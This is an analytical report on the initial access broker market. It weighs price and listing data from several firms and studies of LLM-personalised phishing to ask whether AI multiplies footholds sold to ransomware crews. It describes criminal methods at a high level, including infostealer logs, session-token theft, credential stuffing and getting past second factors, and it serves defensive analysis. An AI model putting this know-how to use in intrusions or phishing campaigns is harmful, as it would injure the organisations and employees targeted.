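# Could AI multiply the supply of network footholds that criminals sell?

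## What is a sellable foothold, and who buys it?

Initial access brokers are criminals who break into the networks of companies and public bodies and sell footholds there instead of exploiting them themselves. A foothold is working, unauthorised access to an organisation's network or accounts that someone else could take over and use. The brokers' best-known customers are ransomware crews, who encrypt or steal a victim's data and demand money for restoring it or keeping it private. Many crews work through ransomware-as-a-service, in which a central group maintains the ransomware while independent criminals, known as affiliates, carry out the attacks and share the ransom with the group.

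AI could matter here because much of a broker's work is repetitive. Brokers and their suppliers write deceptive messages, sort stolen passwords and probe large numbers of internet-facing machines for known flaws. A language model can help with all of these tasks, and an AI agent (a language model connected to tools, which plans and carries out many steps with little human direction) might do large parts of them alone. Brokers and ransomware groups are already experimenting with automation, according to ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026). But Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, according to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), its annual review of the break-ins it investigates.

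More footholds would lead to more ransomware only if criminals could use them. Criminals' monetization capacity, the number of footholds they can turn into money in a given time, depends on their available labour, victims' willingness to pay and the means of cashing out.

### From break-in to ransom

A US court sentenced Aleksei Volkov, a Russian broker, to 81 months in prison, according to Help Net Security's *Russian initial access broker helped ransomware gangs extort millions* (2026). Volkov found flaws in corporate networks, broke in and sold the access. His accomplices then encrypted the victims' data and demanded cryptocurrency. The targets included an engineering firm and a bank, CyberScoop reported from court documents.

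Volkov charged up to $1,000 for access to a network, plus a percentage of the profits, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. The crews demanded between $300,000 and $15 million. Two of at least eight confirmed victims paid a total of about $1.5 million, and Volkov's cut was more than $256,000, or roughly 17% of the ransoms. He would have needed about 256 sales at his top price to earn as much from fees alone, so his income depended heavily on the payment rate, the share of extorted victims who pay.

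Mandiant reconstructed the technical side of another attack, from 2025. Someone visited a compromised website, which infected their machine with a small program for downloading other malware. About 70 minutes later, the group behind that program used it to install a second group's tool. The second group began working in the network roughly 45 minutes after that. It stole more passwords, spread from machine to machine, copied terabytes of data and destroyed the backups before deploying ransomware. The ransomware came from a third party, RansomHub, whose affiliates paid it a $5,000 deposit and 10% of any ransom.

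The two groups in that attack had a standing relationship, so nobody needed to advertise. A broker without a regular customer has to check that the access still works, look up the victim's revenue, set a price and advertise the foothold in a listing. ZeroFox found that listings may give the privilege level (what the account may do on the network), the country, the estimated revenue and the security software in place. Revenue affects the price most because it indicates how large a ransom the victim could pay. Access that defenders seem unlikely to discover also costs more.

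Buyers sometimes advertise too. Mandiant describes ransomware crews posting the countries and company sizes they want and offering 20–50% of the profits for access. If a victim paid $1 million under RansomHub's terms, the operators would take $100,000, and a broker entitled to 20–50% of the remainder would collect $180,000 to $450,000. A broker who sold the same access outright would usually receive a few thousand dollars at most, but would keep the money even if the victim refused to pay.

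The affiliate does most of the work inside the network. Operators concentrate on supplying the ransomware and the negotiation infrastructure, and on managing the extortion. They also run the leak site, a page that names victims to press them to pay. Stolen data lets them threaten even victims with good backups. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports suspected data theft in 77% of the 2025 ransomware intrusions that Mandiant handled, up from 57% the year before. If the victim pays, the participants split the cryptocurrency but still have to convert it into spendable money without leading the police to themselves.

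### Password, login, administrator

Criminals sell several different things as "access". The cheapest is a raw credential, a username and password that nobody has tested. Many come from infostealer logs, the bundles of passwords, cookies and system details that credential-stealing malware takes from one infected machine. A log may also hold a session token, the proof of login that a browser keeps after sign-in. Someone who steals a token that is still valid may be able to get in without the password or the second factor. But a raw credential may be out of date, or belong to a personal account that is of no use to an extortionist.

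Criminals test raw credentials, and the ones that work become validated logins. One method is credential stuffing, which means trying username and password pairs leaked from one service on other services. The yield is the share of attempts, or of stolen items, that produces something usable. A validated login to a company's VPN, the gateway staff use to reach the internal network from outside, is already a foothold that a broker can sell. It gives the buyer only the rights of the employee who owns the login.

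A domain administrator controls a company's Windows network. In Mandiant's cases, attackers with such rights used victims' own management tools to distribute ransomware across thousands of machines. For its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026), the security firm Rapid7 read six months of threads on five criminal forums. It found that domain user, an ordinary employee's level of access, was the most common privilege on offer. Domain user and domain administrator together made up about 75% of the privileges advertised. These figures rely on sellers' descriptions, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate the access they offer.

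Mandiant found that ransomware crews frequently seized administrative control within hours, so for a competent team, turning an employee's access into an administrator's depends more on skill and avoiding discovery than on time. One of Mandiant's cases shows how much discovery can matter. A user downloaded a booby-trapped copy of a common administration program, and the group behind it passed the access to a ransomware crew, which stole customer data and encrypted the network. While investigators were still cleaning up, another infected download let the same group back in, and it passed this foothold to a different crew. The second crew moved between machines and created new accounts, but the defenders were now watching closely. They caught it trying to collect passwords and details of the domain, and had removed it within two hours.

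AI could therefore multiply raw credentials without multiplying administrator footholds. Better phishing or faster sorting of stolen logs gives criminals more passwords and perhaps more validated logins. To turn one of those into an administrator foothold, a criminal still has to take control of an unfamiliar network that someone may be monitoring. AI might help with that too, but it is a different task from collecting credentials, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

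### Why brokers and affiliates divide the work

The usual explanation for why brokers sell footholds instead of extorting the victims themselves is specialisation. ZeroFox estimates that buying access saves a ransomware affiliate weeks of reconnaissance and intrusion, and that the affiliate can then deploy ransomware within hours. The broker avoids some of the risk of extortion. Brokers who use opportunistic methods have another reason to sell. A poisoned website infects whoever visits it, so a broker can end up with too many networks, or too varied a mix, for one team to extort, and can earn something by selling the surplus.

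Splitting the work can also hide who is doing it. The second group in Mandiant's RansomHub case overlaps substantially with Evil Corp, a Russian gang that the US Treasury sanctioned in 2019. The group used to deploy its own ransomware but has since moved to rented brands. Mandiant suggests it may have done so to hide its identity and get around the sanctions.

The broker's protection has limits. The US Justice Department says Volkov agreed to repay known victims at least $9.17 million. That is about 35 times his reported cut from the two ransoms. ZeroFox also reports that some ransomware groups are going back to breaking in themselves instead of buying access from brokers.

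Ransomware crews share this market with other buyers. Brokers buy corporate logins on infostealer markets to test and resell. Data thieves want customer records without having to encrypt anything, and Rapid7 says payment cards and personal data make retailers attractive. Retailers made up 13.1% of the listings it read. Technology firms made up 10.8%, and access to them can open a route into their customers' networks. Government bodies were the largest group, at 14.2%, although Mandiant notes that some crews refuse to buy access to governments because of the risk. Rapid7 names intelligence gathering as one motive in the market, and spies are plausible buyers of government listings, though this is inferred from what is on sale rather than from an observed purchase.

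### How intruders get in

Several firms publish the share of cases that began with each kind of break-in, and their figures differ widely. Rapid7 attributed 43.9% of its 2025 incidents to valid accounts without adequate multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), 24.6% to exploited vulnerabilities and 7.0% to exposed services. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year, instead puts malicious email and phishing at the top.

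| | Rapid7 | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, ransomware-related | Sadayappan and colleagues | Sophos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Incidents of all kinds, 2025 | Investigations with a known way in, 2025 | Ransomware-related investigations with a confirmed way in, 2025 | Ransomware deployments, suspected ways in included, 2025 | Victims' own answers, 2026 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 24.6% | 32% | 27% | about 33% | 18% |
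| Stolen or valid credentials | 43.9% | 9% | 10% | 21% | 23% |
| Email and phishing | 5.3% (all social engineering) | 6% (email only) | – | – | 50% |
| Foothold from another group | – | 10% | 30% | – | – |

*A dash means that the source gives no separate figure for that category.*

The sources disagree partly because they cover different groups. Rapid7 and Mandiant report on their own clients, and 82% of Rapid7's incidents were in North America. Sophos surveyed IT and security leaders about what they believed had happened.

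Differences in labeling probably account for more. If an employee types a password into a fake login page and an intruder uses it on a VPN that asks for nothing else, the victim may call that phishing and one investigator may record a stolen credential. Rapid7 would classify it as missing multi-factor authentication, however the intruder got the password. Often the victim has multi-factor authentication but doesn't use it everywhere. Among Sophos respondents who blamed compromised credentials, 97% had it enabled somewhere, and in its separate casework Sophos found that VPNs, firewall consoles and older applications tended to lack it.

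Estimates can differ even when they draw on the same firm's cases. Mandiant's annual review attributes 10% of ransomware-related cases to stolen credentials, while Sadayappan and colleagues, working mainly from Mandiant's investigations of the same year, arrive at 21%. They included suspected ways in and left out cases that involved only data theft. Counting suspected cases matters for stolen credentials because a login with a correct password leaves little trace of where the password came from. For that reason, Chapman (2026), in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, thinks the true share is most likely far higher than Mandiant's 10%.

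Sophos also asked where in the victim's systems the attack began. Among the 47% of attacks that started with an exploited vulnerability, compromised credentials or brute force (the mass guessing of passwords), 38% began at exposed applications and systems, 30% at user devices, 21% at firewalls, 8% at VPNs and 3% at internet-connected gadgets. Firewalls and VPN gateways are edge devices, appliances that sit between a network and the internet, and by this count about one in seven of all ransomware attacks started at one. Sadayappan and colleagues give these devices a larger role, since most of the exploits they identified or suspected were against common VPNs and firewalls.

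### How much ransomware starts from handed-over access

Mandiant uses the term "prior compromise" for cases in which one group got in through a foothold that a separate group had established. Prior compromise rose from 15% of ransomware-related incidents in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Across all investigations with a known way in, it rose from 8% to 10%.

Ransomware-related incidents made up 13% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, so the 30% corresponds to at most about 4% of its caseload. The base is small enough that a few cases could shift that share. Mandiant also counts intrusions that only provided access for a ransomware group as ransomware-related, even if nobody encrypted anything. This probably makes hand-offs look more common than they are among completed attacks.

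Chapman reads the doubling as a sign of the brokers' growing role, but it is weaker evidence of open sales than that suggests, because Mandiant attributes most of these partnerships to malware distribution services, in which one group spreads malware on another's behalf. The median time between the first break-in and the hand-off also fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is too short to advertise access, negotiate a price and sell it. In many of these cases, the first group's malware automatically installs the second group's, under an arrangement the two made before the victim was infected.

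The 30% includes hand-offs that never passed through a forum, but it also misses some forum purchases. An affiliate who buys a VPN password on a forum and logs in with it may leave no sign of the seller, and Mandiant would then record a stolen credential as the way in.

Many hand-offs also happen outside ransomware. Mandiant found two or more groups dividing the work in 9% of its 2025 incidents, up from 4% in 2022. About 4% of its 2025 caseload combined ransomware with a prior compromise, which suggests that more than half of the hand-offs occurred in cases it did not class as ransomware, though the two counts may not be exactly comparable. Within ransomware, exploits (27%) and brute force (20%) were together more common than prior compromise, so a crew that couldn't buy a foothold would have other ways in.

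## How many footholds are on sale, and at what price?

If AI has already enlarged the supply of footholds, brokers should be offering more of them at lower prices. Several firms monitor the forums and private channels where brokers sell, but the average prices they report have moved in opposite directions, and their counts cover different parts of the market.

### Four sets of prices

The most repeated figure is a 69% fall in the average price of access to a victim, from about $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 to $439 in the first quarter of 2026. It comes from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, published the two prices in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), without a sample size or a method.

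Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports that the average asking price for network access on criminal forums rose from $2,726 in the second half of 2024 to $113,275 in the second half of 2025. The *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2025) from Cyberint, a subsidiary of the security company Check Point, shows that prices hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. ZeroFox says basic access has dropped below $500 and puts domain administrator access at about $8,000.

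| Source | What the figure covers | Earlier average | Later average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkweb IQ | Access to a victim, all kinds | $1,427 (early 2023) | $439 (early 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Asking prices on three forums, then five | $2,726 (late 2024) | $113,275 (late 2025) |
| Cyberint | Asking prices on four forums | $1,979 (2023) | $2,047 (2024) |
| ZeroFox, basic | Lower-tier access | $1,427 (early 2023) | under $500 (early 2026) |
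| ZeroFox, administrator | Domain administrator credentials | – | $8,167 (2026) |

*A dash means that the source gives no earlier figure.*

Prices vary so much that any average depends heavily on the mix of footholds sold. ZeroFox gives a typical range of $100 to $2,000 for a corporate VPN login with few rights, $500 to $5,000 for a domain user and $1,000 to $10,000 for an administrator of a single machine. Access to a large enterprise or a critical sector can cost $50,000 to more than $100,000. The average domain administrator foothold costs about 19 times Darkweb IQ's latest average price for a foothold.

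Sellers also ask different prices for similar footholds. Cyberint profiles a broker called Miyako, whom it credits with breaching a French energy distributor worth $7 billion and part of the FBI. Miyako's average asking price was $562.50. A low price can therefore mean that the foothold is weak, that the seller wants a quick sale, or that buyers don't fully trust the seller.

### How a few listings move an average

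Suppose a forum carries ten listings, at $300, $400, $500, $600, $800, $900, $1,000, $1,500, $4,000 and $10,000. Their mean is $2,000 and their median, the midpoint when sorted by price, is $850. A year later, every seller has halved the price, and a newcomer asks $1 million for access to a multinational. The mean has risen to about $91,800, almost 46 times what it was, while the median has fallen to $450. Anyone who looked only at the mean would wrongly conclude that sellers were generally charging far more for access.

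Something similar happened to Rapid7's average. For 2024, Rapid7 read Exploit, XSS and BreachForums. For 2025 it added RAMP, an invitation-only Russian forum, and DarkForums, an English-language forum with fairly open registration. Rapid7 says DarkForums had by far the highest prices and that these pulled up the overall average. RAMP averaged almost $6,400. If the overall average included every thread, and prices on the three forums from the 2024 sample were in the thousands, DarkForums listings must have averaged roughly $260,000.

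The $113,275 figure is oddly high for a forum that Rapid7 itself describes as a market for low- to mid-tier access. Rapid7 recorded asking prices, which sellers can set as high as they like, so the figure is not evidence that anyone paid such sums.

Prices didn't follow a common trend across the forums that Rapid7 studied in both years. Base prices on Exploit rose sixfold, those on BreachForums halved, and XSS had too few threads left to analyse. Rapid7 concludes that brokers have moved to larger victims and premium prices, but the average claimed revenue of victims on Exploit fell from about $314 million to $58 million. ZeroFox and Cyberint both report a move towards smaller companies. In ZeroFox's data, victims with at least $100 million in revenue fell from 38.1% of listings in 2023 to 30.6% in 2025. Cyberint found that the share with revenues of $5 million to $50 million grew from 53%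 in 2023 to 60.5% in 2024.

Cyberint's price brackets are more informative than its mean. Listings under $1,000 rose from 41% of the total in 2023 to 58% in 2024, so the median, which was $1,000 in 2023, fell below that. Listings at $10,000 or more also grew, from 4% to 7%, which kept the mean from falling. Rapid7's 2024 sample was similar, with a mean above $2,700 but 39% of offers between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. A typical foothold on these forums in 2024 probably cost several hundred dollars.

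### Where the 69% fall comes from

Flashpoint, a threat intelligence firm, makes the strongest claim about AI and prices in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). It says that throughout the first half of 2026 it saw criminals build and release AI agents that automate break-ins. It says the resulting glut of automated tools cut the average cost of access by 69%, from $1,427 to $439.

The dates rule this out, because agents that appeared between January and June 2026 could have influenced only the last few weeks of a three-year decline. The first of Darkweb IQ's two prices is from early 2023. Chainalysis had already published the second by 26 February 2026, the date of an article about its report (Bashir, 2026, *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*).

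Flashpoint also changes the explanation that came with the prices. Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis that there was an oversupply of cheap, hard-to-use access, caused by industrialised ways of collecting access, AI-assisted tools and large numbers of infostealer logs. Flashpoint mentions only AI as a cause, and describes an oversupply of tools instead of footholds.

A price from the middle of the period makes it slightly more plausible that AI contributed to the decline. Chapman, drawing on Chainalysis's annual crime report, puts the average price at about $671 in 2025. If that figure belongs to the same series, about three-quarters of the fall in dollars had happened by then. But the price fell faster in percentage terms afterwards, at a yearly rate of nearly 50% from 2025 to early 2026, compared with roughly 27% a year between early 2023 and 2025. The comparison is rough because it sets the average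 for a whole year against that for a single quarter. Still, something may have sped up the decline in 2025, and AI-assisted tools are a possible reason, although the decline began well before anyone reported agents that could break into companies.

ZeroFox and Help Net Security also report the fall, but their figures probably rest on the same Darkweb IQ measurement. ZeroFox uses the same baseline as Darkweb IQ, $1,427 in early 2023, and gives no source for it. Two firms with separate data would be unlikely to arrive at the same price to the dollar. ZeroFox also applies the figure to "lower-tier" access, whereas Darkweb IQ meant all access. In May 2026 ZeroFox said the price had dropped below $500 by the first quarter of the year. Its *2027 Threat Forecast* later moved that date to the third quarter, and Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums*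 repeated the later date.

Independent sources also show prices falling, but none reproduces a 69% drop. Cyberint collected its own listings, and its price brackets show typical prices dropping between 2023 and 2024. ZeroFox reports that median prices fell for every type of access over three years, apparently its own finding. IBM's *Cloud threat report*, written with data from the intelligence firm Cybersixgill, covers a related product, stolen credentials for cloud services. Their average price fell about 13%, from $11.74 in 2022 to $10.68 in 2023 and $10.23 in 2024. IBM suggests that the market may have become oversaturated.

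The trend in the price of administrator access is less clear. Darkweb IQ says that validated, high-privilege access to large companies still sells for more than other access. ZeroFox's $8,167 is consistent with that, but it is a single price with no earlier figure for comparison, and ZeroFox's falling medians cover all types of access. The most expensive access could be getting cheaper too, from a much higher starting price.

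### Fewer public listings

ZeroFox counted about 620 public listings of network access in the first quarter of 2025 and about 370 in the first quarter of 2026, a drop of 40%. It thinks the drop very likely reflects changes in how brokers sell, and doesn't take it as a sign of less ransomware. Brokers have lost several of their main forums. According to Help Net Security, authorities seized XSS in July 2025 and RAMP in January 2026, and LeakBase went down in March 2026. ZeroFox believes brokers responded by moving to private channels, especially the encrypted messenger Tox.

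Some of ZeroFox's evidence for this move is that the share of public listings mentioning private or encrypted messaging rose from 2.2% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025. But a broker who posts an advertisement with a Tox contact is still advertising in public, so the increase is more direct evidence of private negotiation than of private sales.

Darkweb IQ counts access that brokers offer privately, which allows a rougher but more direct check. The table shows its monthly figures totaled by quarter.

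| Quarter | Public listings (ZeroFox) | Private offers (Darkweb IQ) |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 620 | 1,881 |
| April–June 2025 | 449 | 2,591 |
| July–September 2025 | 425 | 2,594 |
| October–December 2025 | 458 | 1,807 |
| January–March 2026 | 370 | 675 in January alone |

Between the first and second quarters of 2025, public listings fell by 28% and private offers rose by 38%, much as one would expect if brokers were moving from public to private selling. The rest of the year fits that explanation less well. Private offers peaked in June, the month before XSS was seized, and then declined for five straight months. By the last quarter, both counts were below where they had started. Brokers may have moved to channels that neither firm can see, or they may have had less to sell.

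The timing of the seizures doesn't closely match ZeroFox's count either. More than two-thirds of the overall decline happened between the first and second quarters of 2025, before police seized XSS. Infosecurity Magazine reports that BreachForums went offline around 15 April 2025 and returned only in late July, which may explain part of that drop. Public listings then fell only slightly in the quarter of the XSS seizure, and more noticeably, from 458 to 370, in the quarter when RAMP and LeakBase disappeared.

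ZeroFox (2025) said in December that the broker market had "maintained steady growth in 2025", but its later figures show public listings well below their level at the start of that year. Both can be true if the growth was in private sales, but then the public count is a poor guide to the size of the market.

The closures also make it harder to compare samples over time. Rapid7 found almost 200 broker threads on XSS in 2024 and 18 in the second half of 2025. Together, XSS and RAMP supplied 43% of the threads in its latest sample, so anyone who repeats the study will have to replace them with other forums. A change in the average price could then come from the new forums rather than the market, as it did when Rapid7 added DarkForums.

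### What besides AI could lower prices

Infostealer logs are the most obvious alternative, and Darkweb IQ lists them as one of the causes. They mostly add to the supply of basic access, where the evidence for falling prices is strongest.

Brokers' move to smaller victims explains only a little of the fall in prices. High-value access sells for roughly 2.5 times as much as the rest, according to ZeroFox. At that ratio, the decline in large victims from 38.1% to 30.6% of listings would by itself lower the average price by about 7%.

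The move to private channels could have a much larger effect on public averages. Suppose brokers advertise eight basic footholds at $400 each and two administrator footholds at $8,000 each, for an average of $1,920. If they move the two expensive ones to a private channel, the public average drops to $400, although nobody has lowered a price. ZeroFox thinks that mainly high-value access has gone private. Darkweb IQ also watches private offers, so its average may avoid this problem, but Chainalysis doesn't say whether the average includes them.

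Buyers may also be offering less. Ransomware payments that Chainalysis could trace fell by about 8% in 2025, and a crew that expects less money from its victims has reason to pay less for network access.

The number of offers can help to separate these explanations. Growing supply and weakening demand both lower prices, but weakening demand gives sellers no reason to offer more. Darkweb IQ's published year-on-year changes imply that there were about 63% more private offers from January to November 2025 than in the same months of 2024. (December's published change is probably an error, because it implies nearly four times as many offers in December 2024 as in any other month that year.) More offers at lower prices suggest growing supply, although some of the increase must come from brokers who used to advertise publicly.

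In January 2026, there were only 4% more private offers than a year earlier, while the average price had continued to fall. One month is weak evidence, but this doesn't look like a sudden, large increase in new footholds. Weaker demand, lower-quality footholds or competition among the same sellers would each explain the falling price better.

### A market with few regular sellers

Rapid7 found 530 sales threads in the second half of 2025: 221 on DarkForums, 208 on RAMP, 53 on Exploit, 30 on BreachForums and 18 on XSS. Two sellers, Big-Bro and lacrim, posted 78.8% of the threads on RAMP, which is about 164 threads, or 31% of the total across the five forums. Rapid7 thinks Big-Bro is probably the same person as BigBro, who posted most of the offers of Fortinet devices on DarkForums, where Fortinet was the leading type of access.

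The IntelBroker account, the dominant seller on BreachForums in 2024, made 19% of the forum's sales in the second half of that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Police arrested a British man, Kai West, over the account in February 2025. Rapid7 later found about 52% fewer broker threads on the forum than in 2024 and attributed the drop partly to the loss of sellers like IntelBroker.

A few people can therefore make the number of listings rise or fall sharply. Their large share of the listings also suggests that being able to break into companies isn't enough to become a regular supplier. On an invitation-only forum such as RAMP, a seller has to be let in and then persuade buyers that the access is real. Cyberint notes that the most trusted brokers may not advertise individual footholds, and instead leave a standing notice that they have access for sale and wait for buyers to contact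 them. A newcomer with a good AI tool would have footholds to sell but would lack that reputation.

The same concentration would allow supply to grow quickly without new sellers. Big-Bro and lacrim already had customers, and if either had automated the work, the number of listings on RAMP could have doubled. Together they averaged slightly less than one thread a day, a pace that doesn't require automation.

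Prominent brokers may not have broken into all the networks they list. Chainalysis found in its payment data that brokers frequently buy access from other brokers. A prominent seller could therefore be reselling access from dozens of less trusted suppliers, in which case far more people can break into networks than the number of sellers on the forums suggests. The same foothold could also appear in several listings as it passes from one broker to the next.

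### What $14 million in broker income implies

Chainalysis estimates that brokers received at least $14 million in cryptocurrency in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Chapman puts the traced total for 2020 at around $1 million. If all of the 2025 income had come from footholds sold at Darkweb IQ's latest average price of $439, brokers would have made about 32,000 sales. At Rapid7's 2024 average of $2,726, they would have made about 5,100.

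Both results are rough estimates of the number of sales, because they divide 2025 income by average prices from other periods ($439 in early 2026 and $2,726 in late 2024). Chapman's 2025 average of $671 would give about 21,000 sales. Rapid7's average is also based on asking prices, and buyers may haggle or not buy at all. A real count would require the average price of the sales that produced the $14 million, which nobody has published.

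The income total is also imperfect. It includes only payments to addresses that Chainalysis has linked to brokers, and the firm expects it to grow as it identifies more of them. If one broker buys a foothold from another and resells it to a ransomware crew, the total includes two payments for one foothold. Some of the money also comes from buyers unconnected to ransomware.

Profit shares distort the calculation further. If Chainalysis counted a payment the size of Volkov's $256,000 as broker income, dividing by $439 would count it as 583 sales. But its total for broker income is too small to include many such payments. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransoms for 2025. If brokers had received 20%, the low end of what crews offer, of just a tenth of that money, their shares alone would have exceeded $16 million. So either profit shares are rare, or most are paid to addresses that Chainalysis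 hasn't linked to brokers.

As another check, Darkweb IQ's private offers for 2025 add up to 8,873 and ZeroFox's public listings to about 1,950, or roughly 10,800 together if none appear in both. If all of them had sold at $671, brokers would have earned about $7.3 million, around half of what Chainalysis traced. The other half could come from sales that neither firm saw, expensive administrator footholds, listings that contained several networks, or resale. An estimate of 32,000 sales would require about three times as many footholds as the two firms saw on offer.

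Chainalysis also looked for a link between broker income and later attacks. It took the quarter of days in 2025 when brokers earned the most and tracked ransomware activity for 30 days after each. Ransom payments rose above their usual level almost at once, and the number of US victims on leak sites rose after a lull of about ten days. The firm concludes that broker income can serve as an early warning. But these high-income days came every four days on average, so their 30-day windows overlapped almost completely. This makes it difficult to tell which payments to brokers came before which attacks, let alone whether the payments led to the attacks.

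Some footholds never lead to a listing or payment that anyone could count. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, partly to a stockpile of access it already held. The group had no victims in August 2025 and claimed 166 in the first three months of 2026. AI could help a crew find and stockpile its own footholds without affecting the prices or listings that these firms track.

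## How much access does AI-written phishing add?

Phishing is an obvious place to look for new footholds, because it involves a lot of writing and AI writes well. Before a broker has anything to sell, an attacker has to choose targets, write to them, get the message delivered, persuade someone to click, capture a login or session, get past the second factor and reach an account that a buyer would pay for. AI has made the first two stages far less work, but the later ones depend more on infrastructure and on the victim's defences.

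### The stages AI makes cheaper

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves as they researched four targets and wrote to them by hand. Each target took about 34 minutes, and more than two-thirds of that time went to research. Their AI tool searched the web, profiled each target and wrote a tailored email for about four cents. Its profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the people in their experiment, although those people had already told the researchers their affiliation and field.

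In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) gave their system only email addresses. Using small open models on a single graphics processor, it needed about 45 seconds and $0.03 per message. It could personalise messages for only about half of the 7,741 employees at the German university they studied, because the rest had no public information linked to their addresses.

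AI helps less with getting phishing emails delivered. Mail filters consider the sender as well as the text, and a language model can't give a new domain a good reputation. But it can vary the wording so that filters can't match an email to earlier copies. Coding agents can also build fake login pages, the subject of *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), but criminals could already rent such pages as part of a phishing kit.

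The same paper notes that a click is often not enough to compromise a system, because security tools check links and block automatic downloads. The person who clicks may close the page without typing anything. If they do enter a password, the second factor may stop the intruder, and even an account the intruder gets into may be useless to a buyer. Experiments rarely measure what happens after the click. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious the emails looked instead of measuring clicks, because testing such messages on their targets raises ethical problems.

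### Where the 54% figure comes from

Microsoft (2025) stated in its *Digital Defense Report* that AI-automated phishing emails achieved click rates of 54%, compared with 12% for standard attempts. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* and other coverage reported this as Microsoft's finding. But the endnote to Microsoft's paragraph cites Heiding and colleagues, whose results were exactly 54% and 12%. They are also the source of the paragraph's claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The figures almost certainly describe their experiment, not attacks Microsoft observed.

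That experiment had 101 participants, who were recruited around universities with the offer of a $5 gift card or donation and who expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked a link. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same participants and click rates, so its data are no newer.

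With so few people, the 12% represents about three clicks, and the 54% has a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points either way. The comparison message was also unusual, because the researchers started from real spam and toned it down until mail programs stopped blocking it. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person.

An earlier experiment by the same team, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), tested 112 people. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, emails written by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44%, and those that people wrote using psychological techniques reached up to 79%. AI therefore seems to have caught up with human experts between 2023 and 2024, but mostly because the click rate for human-written emails fell by 25 points, while the rate for AI-written emails rose by only 10.

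### A test on 7,741 employees

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test as part of the university's phishing training. They sent AI-personalised emails to 3,310 employees and generic ones to most of the others. A senior security researcher also wrote individual emails to 100 people, with five minutes to research each person and two to write each email.

| Type of message | Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Czybik and colleagues, 2026 |
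|---|---|---|
| Generic, not written by AI | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | – | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human edits | 56% | – |
| Written by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |

*Share of recipients who clicked. A dash means that the study did not test that type. The 10.0% is a share of emails sent; as a share of those delivered, like the other 2026 figures, it is 10.4%.*

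AI did not measurably improve the generic message, the kind used in most mass phishing. Cleaner grammar alone apparently doesn't get many more clicks.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because they sent personalised emails only to people with public information, and most of the generic ones to people without it. About 600 people with public information also received generic emails. In this group, the AI-written version had a click rate of 5.6% to 7.6%, depending on how much information was online, and the human-written version had a rate of 3.3% to 6.1%. The click rate for personalised emails was about one and a half times that of the generic AI-written version and roughly twice that of the human-written one. Even these estimates are rough, because there were only about 100 people for each message and level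 of information.

A criminal might also do better than 10%, because the university had warned employees that a phishing exercise was coming and the researchers avoided the most capable commercial models. The expert reached 24.2% with the same information, so more persuasive messages were possible. But the university had whitelisted the sending server in its spam filter, an advantage no criminal would have.

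Click rates in other field tests vary so much with the setting that no single figure represents AI phishing in general. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* describes a study of about 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation did as well as those written by communications professionals. Czybik and colleagues mention another study, of 36,699 recipients, in which click rates exceeded 30%, particularly at smaller companies.

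### From 10,000 messages to a few footholds

This example compares a generic phishing campaign with an AI-personalised one. The click rates come from an experiment, and the other rates are assumptions chosen to show how the stages combine.

| Stage | Rate | Basis | Generic | AI-personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | – | Example | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reach an inbox | 50% | Assumed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
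| Recipient clicks | 4% or 10% | Rounded from Czybik and colleagues | 200 | 500 |
| Victim completes the login | 30% | Assumed | 60 | 150 |
| Attacker gets past the second factor | 20% | Assumed | 12 | 30 |
| Account is worth selling and still open | 25% | Assumed | 3 | 7.5 |

AI adds 4.5 footholds per 10,000 messages in this example. Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of footholds, so the most important rate is the one that could change the most. If AI wrote as persuasively as the human expert and 24% of recipients clicked, the campaign would produce 18 footholds. If filters recognised the campaign and let only 10% of messages through, it would produce 1.5.

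The share of attempts that get past the second factor varies even more. If the attacker used a tool that got past it 60% of the time, the same 500 clicks would yield 22.5 footholds. If the targets used a phishing-resistant login, such as a security key that responds only to the genuine site, and only 1% of attempts got through, those clicks would yield about 0.4. Microsoft says that modern multi-factor authentication reduces the risk of identity compromise by more than 99%. But over 97% of the identity attacks it sees are password guessing, so that figure is of little help in estimating the risk when an attacker tricks victims into completing the login themselves.

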